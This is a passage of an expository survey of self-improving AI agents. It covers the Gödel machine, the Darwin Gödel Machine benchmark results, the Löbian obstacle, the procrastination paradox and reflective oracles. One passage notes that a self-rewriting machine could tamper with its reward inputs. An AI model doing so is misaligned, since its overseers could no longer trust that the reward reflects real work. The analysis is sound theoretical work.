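The assumption of consistency matters because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the target theorem for a disastrous rewrite. But consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose an axiom wrongly implies that the machine has 30,000 steps left when it has only 15,000. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine can prove that the 10,000-step rewrite is worthwhile, but it will earn 100 units with the rewrite instead of 150 without it. We can conclude that the rewrite raises utility only if the axioms are also true. Schmidhuber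 acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests a version of the machine in which theorems hold only with some probability.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a listable set of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem.

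He also describes an easy case in which the machine starts with AIXI(t,l), which spends a very long time preparing before it acts. If the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, a short proof could show that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. For most tasks, we don't know in advance whether the machine can feasibly find the proofs it needs.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that proving an improvement in utility is different from proving that an agent can decide a task that was beyond its available resources. A machine that doubles its speed may double its reward while still solving only problems that it could have solved before with enough time.

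### Supermarkets and changes of goal

Schmidhuber expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than large ones. In his example, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent doesn't have time to work out the best route to the supermarket. But it may be able to prove that it will go hungry tonight unless it leaves now, so it changes only what it does in the next half hour and works out the route and tomorrow's plans later.

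The agent in this example uses a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so it may change itself whenever it can prove that the change won't make things worse. The proof must still cover the rest of the agent's life, because leaving now mustn't interfere with anything better that the old program would have done. The 8:30 closing time makes this easier to prove, because a search that continues past it can't produce any food tonight.

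The machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is an improvement according to the current one. Suppose it considers a new function that awards 1,000 points per step for doing nothing. The target theorem compares the two alternatives using the current function. If doing nothing would earn 0 units of reward under that function and continuing would earn 300, the machine rejects the change. It might accept a new function that leads to the same actions but takes less time to compute.

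This rule protects the utility function but not the machine's other abilities. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. In such environments, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The rule also does not prevent the machine from tampering with its inputs, because equation (1) counts any rewards the machine receives.

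### Building a program that can inspect itself

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described his work on an implementation. He divides the machine into a Solver that does the useful work, a Searcher that looks for provable improvements, and a Scheduler that shares time between the two. The Searcher can inspect and change all three.

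To run them, he built a programming system called Sleight. A program running on it can read and modify its own code, its variables and the list of procedures it is executing. Sleight divides all computation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself. By default, Sleight pauses a process while another part of the program inspects it, so that the memory doesn't change while it is being read. A program can also inspect a process as it runs.

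Earlier designs for self-inspecting programs were based on an infinite tower of interpreters (programs that execute other programs), each running the one below it. Sleight has a single interpreter and keeps the states of the others on a stack. To inspect the next level up, it takes a state off the stack and runs it. Steunebrink objects that in a truly infinite tower, the rules governing the machine's behaviour would never reach a foundation, leaving nothing definite to reason about.

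He considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but not that of proof. In 2013 he was still working out how to describe the system's rules inside a program that the system itself was running, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Automated theorem provers usually rely on their data staying fixed, but here the data would include the prover itself while it was running, with limited time and memory.

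### Testing instead of proving

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that an agent prove a change is beneficial before making it. They argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a new testing tool might help or hinder a coding program, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system therefore modifies itself and then measures the result on programming tasks.

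Schmidhuber had also relied on measurement in the 1990s, in his success-story algorithm. It let a learner change its own policy and periodically undid changes that had not led to faster reward over the learner's life so far. He later regarded the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, because measuring past changes doesn't necessarily favour provably optimal ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the single-life problem by working on copies. Each new version attempts tasks that the researchers can reset, and a bad version doesn't replace the program that produced it.

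The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, and only the program around it changes. In each round, the system

1. picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring;
2. has the parent study the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature and add that feature to its own code;
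3. tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A new agent can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The procedure has no equivalent of the target theorem, because the system can keep a new version without first determining that it is better. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are also fixed, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its search.

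Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains problems from real Python repositories, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, each new agent attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could edit code. If it solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive, it attempted another 140. A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks.

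| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same agents with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
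| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements included more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that attempts a task several times and picks the best answer. Two control experiments suggest that the design matters. The gains soon levelled off when the original agent made all the modifications, and a single bad change made later progress harder when the system kept only its latest version.

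Scores from the search also tend to overstate how much the agents have improved. If 80 agents each had an independent 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best of them would score about 55% on average, through luck alone. Testing the leading agents on 200 tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, so its gain over the starting agent fell from 24 percentage points to 16.5. The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot, which its search hadn't used, and this is better evidence of a general improvement.

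### What does a benchmark score leave out?

A benchmark score measures the share of tasks an agent solves, while equation (1) measures the reward it can earn in the time it has left. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks with one attempt at each, and another solves 50% but needs three attempts at each. The second has the higher score, but if there are always more tasks to do and each gives the same reward, the first earns more than twice as much in a given time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, extra computation counts against an agent only if it exceeds a time limit.

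Another difference is that the rule for picking parents doesn't depend on how many of the 80 rounds remain. An agent that scores poorly but might have excellent descendants is worth developing in round 10, but in round 80 there is no time left to benefit from them. A Gödel machine would take the remaining rounds into account, as it does when it declines the 10,000-step rewrite near the end of its life.

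Zhang and colleagues assume an agent that is better at programming will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a programming task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, reports a mismatch between the two abilities. It proposes judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The proposed measure, clade metaproductivity, combines the benchmark scores of an agent's descendants.

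Suppose agent A scores 50% and its three children score 28%, 30% and 32%, while agent B scores 40% and its children score 45%, 48% and 51%. A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour A, but one guided by their children's average scores would favour B, by 48% to 30%. The children's average is closer to value to go because it reflects what an agent leads to later.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing each agent's true clade metaproductivity is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But a real search has to estimate this quantity from the descendants it has produced. A new agent has none, and an agent with two unsuccessful children may have been unlucky. The theorem identifies a good quantity to estimate, but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough to give the same decisions as a proof.

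### Successors in 2026

Several later systems change what the search measures or which parts of the system it can modify. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own modification procedure. This brings it closer to Schmidhuber's idea of a machine with no fixed part, although it still relies on tests.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a reviewer agent gives an early judgement on each Polyglot task before the system runs the full evaluation. This could save time on poor candidates. The reviewer evolves together with the coding agent, so part of the standard of success changes during the search, though the full Polyglot evaluation still provides an outside check. A Gödel machine may also change its standard, but only with a proof that the change is better by the old standard.

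Another system, AIDE², is closer to the Gödel machine in how it accepts changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the test makes it harder for the search to adapt to particular tasks, but a system that reuses the same test many times will still tend to select rewrites that scored well by luck.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* also lists results for 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of them (56.7%). The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), whose subtitle calls its method "comparative evolution", solved 47 (78.3%) and reached 93.3% on Polyglot. These figures don't show how much better one search method is than another, because the systems used different language models. The Mendel result comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used a version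 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its SWE-bench score of 50.0%.

The benchmark has also turned out to be less reliable than these researchers assumed. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed to solve. It reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

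These faults affect absolute scores more than the comparison between an agent and its descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same language model throughout its SWE-bench run, so memorized solutions alone can't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, although better tools may have helped the model use them. Faulty tests can still distort the search, because an agent that happens to match a test's unstated requirements scores higher, and is more likely to become a parent, than one whose correct solution the test rejects.

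## Can such an agent trust its later versions?

A Gödel machine can't check its successor's later rewrites one by one, because they depend on inputs that haven't arrived and on proofs it hasn't found. It needs a more general reason to expect good results, for example, that its successor will act only on correct proofs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself.

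The difficulty is that a consistent machine can't prove in general that a successor with the same axioms will reach only true conclusions.

### A successor that acts on proofs

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that is slightly simpler than a Gödel machine. Its fallback policy gives a default action for every input. Its suggester, a cleverer program that the agent doesn't fully trust, may propose a different action, along with a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise.

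This agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it departs from that policy only when it has a proof that the action it takes instead is at least as good. This argument assumes that the statements the agent proves are true.

The agent then has to make the same argument about its successor. Suppose its default action is worth 6, and the suggester proposes installing a new version of the same design. The next input will be "calm" or "storm" with equal probability. The new version's own default earns 8 after "calm" and 4 after "storm", for an average of 6. Installing it is therefore at least as good as the present default, provided that the new version never does worse than its own default. To show that the new version meets this condition, the agent has to know that whatever the new version proves about its options is true.

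Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the agent's formal system, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and let $\mathcal{A}'$ be the new version's. The formula $\Box_{\mathcal{A}'}\varphi$ means that φ (phi) has a proof in $\mathcal{A}'$. The agent needs to prove, within $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\Box_{\mathcal{A}'}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement φ that compares one of the new version's actions with its default. Fallenstein and Soares show that this premise completes the proof. It would be natural for the new version to keep the old axioms, so that $\mathcal{A}' = \mathcal{A}$, but in that case the agent can't prove the premise.

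### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

As noted earlier, the agent's formal system leaves some true statements unprovable if it is consistent. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, its own consistency is one of them. In symbols, if $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent, then

$$\mathcal{A} \nvdash \neg\Box_{\mathcal{A}}(0=1),$$

where $\nvdash$ means "does not prove" and ¬ means "not". The premise above would give the agent exactly this forbidden proof. With 0 = 1 as φ, it becomes "if $\mathcal{A}$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 isn't 1, it follows that $\mathcal{A}$ has no such proof and is therefore consistent.

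Löb's theorem extends the result to every other statement:

$$\text{if } \mathcal{A} \vdash \Box_{\mathcal{A}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } \mathcal{A} \vdash \varphi.$$

We can derive it from Gödel's theorem. Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ proves the premise for φ, and add "φ is false" to $\mathcal{A}$ as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can prove that $\mathcal{A}$ has no proof of φ, because such a proof would make φ true. The enlarged system is inconsistent exactly when $\mathcal{A}$ proves φ, so it can also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that $\mathcal{A}$ proves φ.

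In the weather example, suppose that shutting down after "calm" earns 0 and the default earns 8. If the agent could prove the premise for this comparison, it could also prove that 0 is at least 8. More generally, it could prove that every action is at least as good as the new version's default.

The agent can prove the premise only when it has already proved φ itself. It can then trust the successor's conclusion but gains nothing by leaving the question to the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this problem the Löbian obstacle and credit its description to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The obstacle arises even if all the agent's axioms are true.

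### Both sides of the target theorem

A Gödel machine faces the obstacle twice, because its target theorem compares rewriting now with continuing unchanged. If the rewrite produces another machine that acts on proofs, the current machine has to trust its successor's proofs. To evaluate continuing unchanged, it also has to predict what its own proof searcher would do.

Suppose the machine finds a simple program that would earn 400 units and never rewrite itself. The present program would earn 300 if it made no further rewrites. To justify the switch, the machine must prove that continuing to run the present program, which might still rewrite itself, is worth less than 400. But if its axioms contain a contradiction, the searcher could find a proof in favour of any program, including one that happens to earn 1,000. The machine can't rule this out, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent.

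Fallenstein and Soares show that the natural argument for self-improvement fails here, but the machine may still be able to justify some rewrites in another way. Suppose it spends 50 of every 100 steps searching for proofs and 50 earning reward, and a rewrite would halve the steps the search needs. If it spends the 25 saved steps earning reward, it can still examine the same proofs at the same times. Later rewrites should then be much the same with or without the change, so the machine may not have to decide whether they are good. If it uses the saved steps to examine more proofs instead, it has to justify rewrites that the old search would not have reached.

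### Successors with weaker axioms

An agent can trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. Let $\mathcal{A}_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $\mathcal{A}_1$ contain these axioms together with the premise that whatever $\mathcal{A}_0$ proves is true, let $\mathcal{A}_2$ add the same premise about $\mathcal{A}_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $\mathcal{A}_7$ can approve a successor that uses $\mathcal{A}_6$, which can approve one that uses $\mathcal{A}_5$:

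$$\mathcal{A}_7 \rightarrow \mathcal{A}_6 \rightarrow \mathcal{A}_5 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \mathcal{A}_0.$$

After seven rewrites, the agent has reached $\mathcal{A}_0$ and can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution particularly satisfactory.

The agent has a limited number of levels left, which can affect when it should rewrite itself. Suppose it has 100 steps left and earns 1 unit per step. It can switch now to a program that earns 1.1 per step, and in 20 steps it will be able to switch to one that earns 2. Both programs would act on proofs, so each switch uses up a level. With two levels left, the agent should make both switches and earn 22 + 160 = 182. With one level left, it should wait for the second program and earn 20 + 160 = 180, because using its only level now would earn only 110.

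### The procrastination paradox

It may seem that we should simply give the agent the missing premise as an axiom. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for pressing a button, and it makes no difference when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and its default is to press. If it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same program. It can then reason as follows:

1. If it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
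2. Whatever the next version proves is true.
3. In both cases, waiting now leads to a reward of 1, which is as good as pressing now.

The agent therefore waits. At the next step it goes through the same argument and waits again. It never presses the button, so it gets 0.

Fallenstein and Soares formalize this argument and call it the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do some work later. By Löb's theorem, an agent with this extra axiom is inconsistent, so its false conclusion isn't surprising. But the informal argument requires only enough trust in the next version's reasoning, and other kinds of agent might have that trust too.

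In the earlier example where the reward for acting at step $t$ was $1 - 1/t$, there was no best time to act. Here every time is equally good, so the agent's reasoning alone causes the failure. The agent waits because its rule accepts an alternative that is only as good as the default, as Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem does. A rule that requires strict improvement would make it press the button. But if the reward rose slightly with each step, waiting would seem strictly better, and this rule would fail too.

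An agent that uses ordinary ZFC can't prove the second step of the argument, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents the paradox for this agent. An agent that starts with $\mathcal{A}_7$ and moves down one level each time it waits can put off pressing seven times, but it has to press once it reaches $\mathcal{A}_0$.

We could also try an endless chain of systems in which each proves that all the next one's theorems are true. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem about such chains by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If all the systems contain the usual axioms of arithmetic, their theorems can all be true only in nonstandard models, which are number systems with extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system in the chain could prove that the agent presses the button at some step, even though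 the agent doesn't press it at step 1, step 2 or any other ordinary step.

### What does a finite lifetime change?

If the agent knows that step $T$ is its last, the paradox disappears. At step $T$ there is no later version to rely on, so waiting is worth 0 and the agent presses. It can work backwards from there to show that waiting at earlier steps does no harm. However, an agent that knows $T$ but has already adopted the inconsistent axiom can still prove that 0 is at least 1, and if its suggester finds that proof, it may wait even at step $T$.

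The agent does not need to know $T$ exactly. If it has a 1% chance of dying before the next step, waiting is worth at most 0.99, compared with 1 for pressing now. It can prove this without assuming anything about its successor's proofs. But if it can always extend its life by another step without risk or loss of utility, there is always a later version and the paradox returns.

A bound on lifetime also helps with the Löbian obstacle. If the agent will live for at most 1,000 more steps, and each rewrite takes at least one step, starting with $\mathcal{A}_{1000}$ gives it enough levels for every rewrite. Its successors can work with weaker axioms because they have fewer rewrites left to approve.

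If no bound is known, the agent could start with a system $\mathcal{A}_\omega$ that combines all the numbered systems. It can approve a successor at any numbered level, so it can delay choosing a level until its first rewrite, when it may know more about how long it will live. Starting three levels above $\mathcal{A}_\omega$ would allow three rewrites before that choice. After the choice, the agent can't add levels by the same method. If it then finds a way to live longer, the extra time may be worth less because it can no longer approve rewrites.

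A finite lifetime also limits a successor to reading finitely many proofs, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent $\mathcal{A}$ from proving that no proof below a given length leads to a contradiction. In principle, $\mathcal{A}$ could check every candidate, but for proofs of 1,000 bits there are about $10^{301}$ strings. Logicians know of much shorter arguments, but their length still grows with the limit on proof length.

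Löb's theorem also has a version for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if a short proof showed that much longer proofs about some question were reliable, there would also be a fairly short proof that answered the question. So for an agent with a bounded life, what was impossible instead takes time spent finding proofs. Equation (1) accounts for that time because finding proofs uses up steps.

The obstacle disappears near the end of the machine's life. Suppose finding a proof and switching together take at least 5,000 steps, and only 4,000 will remain after the rewrite under consideration. The machine can then rule out any further rewrites, whether or not it makes this one. But this is also when it has the least time left to benefit from a rewrite.

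### Schmidhuber's replies

In the technical report, Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites won't be destructive because the proof in favour of the first rewrite already covers them. If the axioms are true, this answers the worry that an approved rewrite might lead to harm. But it doesn't settle whether the machine can find such a proof, which is what Fallenstein and Soares ask.

Undecidability raises another question. Rice's theorem, for example, says that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of the functions that programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the machine ignores any improvement it can't prove, and that results about infinitely many inputs matter little to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events. The second point answers Rice's theorem well, because the machine needs to prove something only about particular programs over one lifetime.

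It is less convincing as an answer to the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine will speed up parts of its proof searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs, rather than stop searching for proofs altogether. Its successors will then still act on proofs, so the obstacle applies to the kind of rewrite he considers typical. The bound on the machine's life helps only if the machine has the resources to find the longer proofs.

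He also argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either." This is a fair reply to the claim that human programmers have access to proofs that a machine could never find, but people also make changes without proof. A programmer who speeds up a theorem prover doesn't first prove that its axioms are consistent, and Fallenstein and Soares's argument for their agent relies on believing that its theorems are true. That confidence could be mistaken, but it lets people make changes that a Gödel machine's rule excludes. A designer could also add a new axiom because it seemed true, whereas in Schmidhuber's example of a machine changing its axioms, the machine adds only theorems it can derive from the old ones.

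Schmidhuber also says that the probabilistic version of his machine would avoid certain consistency problems. For example, if an axiom gives a sensor a 99% chance of working, a wrong reading doesn't contradict it. This deals with conflicts between the axioms and the machine's observations. The Löbian obstacle remains if the machine still needs proofs of statements about probabilities, since it must still trust its successor's proofs of them. Fallenstein and Soares's model already allows for an uncertain environment.

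### Trusting only some conclusions

A more promising repair is for the agent to trust its successor only about certain kinds of statement. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of true systems in which each proves that the next is right about statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ (psi) for any given ℓ. The agent can move from one system to the next without running out of levels. This doesn't conflict with the theorem about nonstandard models, which applies only when each system trusts the next about every statement.

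"The agent never breaks the button" has the right form, because for every ℓ we can check whether the agent has broken the button by step ℓ. "The agent eventually presses the button" lacks this form, because an agent that hasn't pressed the button by step ℓ might still press it later, so no finite check can refute the statement. The restricted kind of trust therefore doesn't support the argument that leads to endless waiting.

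Comparisons of utility can have the right form if rewards are discounted. Let $e_t(a)$ be the expected reward $t$ steps from now if the agent takes action $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\gamma_t$ be its weight. If the weights have a finite sum, $a$ is at least as good as the default $b$ exactly when, for all $m$ and $n$,

$$\sum_{t \le m} \gamma_t\, e_t(a) + \sum_{t > m} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t \le n} \gamma_t\, e_t(b).$$

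The second sum counts every reward after step $m$ as 1 and shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. A computer can check each pair $m, n$ if all the quantities are computable fractions and it is given the sum of all the weights.

Equation (1) has no discounting, but a known limit on the agent's lifetime makes both totals finite. A risk of death can also serve as the discount if the agent can't reduce it below some fixed level. If the agent can keep itself alive indefinitely, a comparison of the totals could depend on rewards arbitrarily far in the future.

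Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric polymorphism lets every version of the agent use the same axioms, which include an unknown whole number κ (kappa) that acts as a count of the remaining levels. If κ is above 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Because the axioms hold for every value of κ, including 0, the agent can't prove that any levels remain or that they have run out. A comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* makes a similar point in response to the worry that a late version would discover that κ was too small. It adds that such an agent can always approve a successor like itself.

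But the guarantee weakens with each version it passes through. If a successor proves that a plan works for κ above 7, its predecessor can conclude only that the plan works for κ above 8. Setting κ to 1,000 is enough for a life with at most 1,000 rewrites, but no whole number is large enough if the number of rewrites is unlimited.

### Using probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could also act on probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about its own beliefs, without waiting for proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a system of this kind, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form.

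Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take up Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent's properties "tile" if the agent doesn't want to change them later. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before seeing its current input.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so rewriting is never strictly better. But the first version makes every choice in advance, so no version has to trust choices it can't predict. The theorem's assumptions also don't suit equation (1), where a faster program may earn more reward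 and a slower one can't copy its behaviour. The theorem shows that the agent has no reason to change how it chooses, but not that it can approve a useful improvement.

If the agent makes its choices separately, it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, forgetting its first choice before it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability $q$ to its other choice being red, green is worth $10(1-q)$ and red $5q$, so it chooses red whenever $q$ is above 2/3. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to choose green both times.

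Demski and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that an agent that makes separate choices doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself. They assume that there are no such coordination problems and that each rewrite can change only one later choice. The agent doesn't have to know what it will choose later, but its estimate of how good that choice will be must be at least as high as if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

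*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this last assumption by allowing an error. If the agent's estimate may be too low by 0.1, it may prefer to rewrite itself, but by a margin of at most 0.1. Ensuring that the agent keeps its properties also requires the error to tend to zero as the agent learns, for all the later choices that its rewrites could affect. An agent with a short life may have to decide on important rewrites while the error is still large.

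Logical induction, a method developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Its beliefs need only be hard to exploit through bets, not impossible to exploit. Demski and colleagues use it as a starting point for more realistic results but identify two problems. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent shouldn't commit itself to a plan based on them. Also, at any time it has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a full description of its beliefs is much longer than any of those statements. An agent using it therefore can't plan for its future beliefs the way it plans for future inputs.

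Demski and colleagues describe unpublished work in which Sam Eisenstat proposes a modification that deals with the second problem. They conjecture that further conditions would make a tiling theorem possible, but they don't yet have a proof.

### Keeping part of the agent fixed

One reader of *seeking collaborators*, a post about this research, would prefer to assume a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, which might make some desirable properties easier to prove. In a Gödel machine, this could mean fixing the proof checker and the rule for accepting rewrites. The designers would have to trust these parts, but the machine would no longer need to justify them. It could judge each new program by the reward that program would earn without further rewrites, so it wouldn't need to predict proofs it hasn't found.

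With this simpler rule, the machine loses the global optimality that Schmidhuber claims for it. In the earlier example with 30,000 steps left, the machine would switch immediately to a program that earns 400 units, even though waiting for a better program would earn 685.

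## What changes when the agent is part of its environment?

A fixed proof checker is still a pattern of bits in a physical machine, and anything that can reach the machine can change those bits. The theory of AIXI leaves this out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so its beliefs about that world should cover its own behaviour, and its surroundings may alter its inputs or its program.

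### Why AIXI is missing from its own M

The guarantees for mixture agents assume that $M$ contains the true distribution μ. If the agent is part of its world, μ describes a world in which something computes the agent's actions, so $M$ must include such worlds. An algorithm can approximate every environment in AIXI's $M$, and the mixture ξ, from below, but it can't approximate AIXI's choice of action this way. If its current estimates for two actions are 0.5 and 0.6, both may still rise, and the first may overtake the second at any time. AIXI's $M$ therefore excludes worlds that contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI as an opponent.

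Adding the missing worlds one at a time doesn't help. Suppose two agents play a game, and we add the second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses. This changes the first agent's beliefs, so its best policy may change to one that the second agent's hypotheses don't include. If we add that policy too, the second agent's policy may change in turn.

We could also let the hypotheses use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can, such as whether a given program ever halts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why an ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem. The best predictor for the enlarged class makes predictions that programs with this oracle can't compute. Programs with a stronger oracle can compute them, but allowing those programs as hypotheses enlarges the class again, and the best predictor for the new class is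 again outside it.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program $T$ outputs 1 after a history $h$ with probability greater than a fraction $p$.

A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that call it without contradiction, because it may answer at random, but only when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with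 probability exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed.

In the formal definition, $\lambda_T(1 \mid h)$ is the probability that $T$ outputs 1, and $\lambda_T(0 \mid h)$ the probability that it outputs 0. For every $T$ and $h$ there must be a number $q$ with

$$\lambda_T(1 \mid h) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - \lambda_T(0 \mid h),$$

such that the oracle says yes whenever $p < q$ and no whenever $p > q$. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proved that such an oracle exists. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that at least one is limit-computable, so an algorithm can produce answers that eventually settle on the right ones.

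A program can find $q$ to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval. If $q$ is 0.3, the oracle answers that $q$ is below ½, above ¼, below 3/8 and below 5/16, so $q$ lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Choosing between two actions takes only one question. Suppose their values are 0.7 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ plus half the difference, or 0.55. The oracle answers that this probability is above ½, so the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then the two actions are equally good.

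An AIXI-like agent can therefore run on the same kind of machine as the worlds it considers, and those worlds can include the agent. Several agents can also share one oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this to avoid the infinite regress of players reasoning about each other.

This solution assigns the missing probability to outputs. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never answers. The oracle may give output 1 any probability $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5, so it divides the missing 0.2 arbitrarily between the two outputs. The completed hypotheses have no missing probability to represent death, so an agent that uses them needs an explicit death input.

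### Can an agent predict its own actions?

A simpler idea is to apply Solomonoff's ordinary mixture to the whole sequence of actions and inputs. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. For some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI's beliefs never converge to the rule that the reward equals the action.

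Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this difficulty because its hypotheses take the actions as given, so they don't lose weight for failing to predict what the agent does. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis must also predict the actions, which the copying rule alone doesn't do.

This result covers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that the normalized mixture can learn any deterministic environment. Whether this extends to stochastic environments is an open question.

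Kusum shows that a mixture built with a reflective oracle learns the copying rule whatever the actions are. The proof uses a hypothesis ν that predicts each reward by copying the preceding action, and predicts actions with the mixture's own probabilities. A program with the oracle can compute those probabilities, so ν is in the mixture's class. Suppose ν has weight $2^{-20}$. The mixture then gives every history at least $2^{-20}$ times the probability that ν gives it. Both assign the same probabilities to the actions, so the product of the mixture's probabilities for the correct rewards never falls below $2^{-20}$. The mixture can therefore give the correct reward a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times. This argument doesn't work for the ordinary mixture. No algorithm can in general approximate that mixture's conditional predictions from below, so the corresponding ν isn't guaranteed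 to be in its class.

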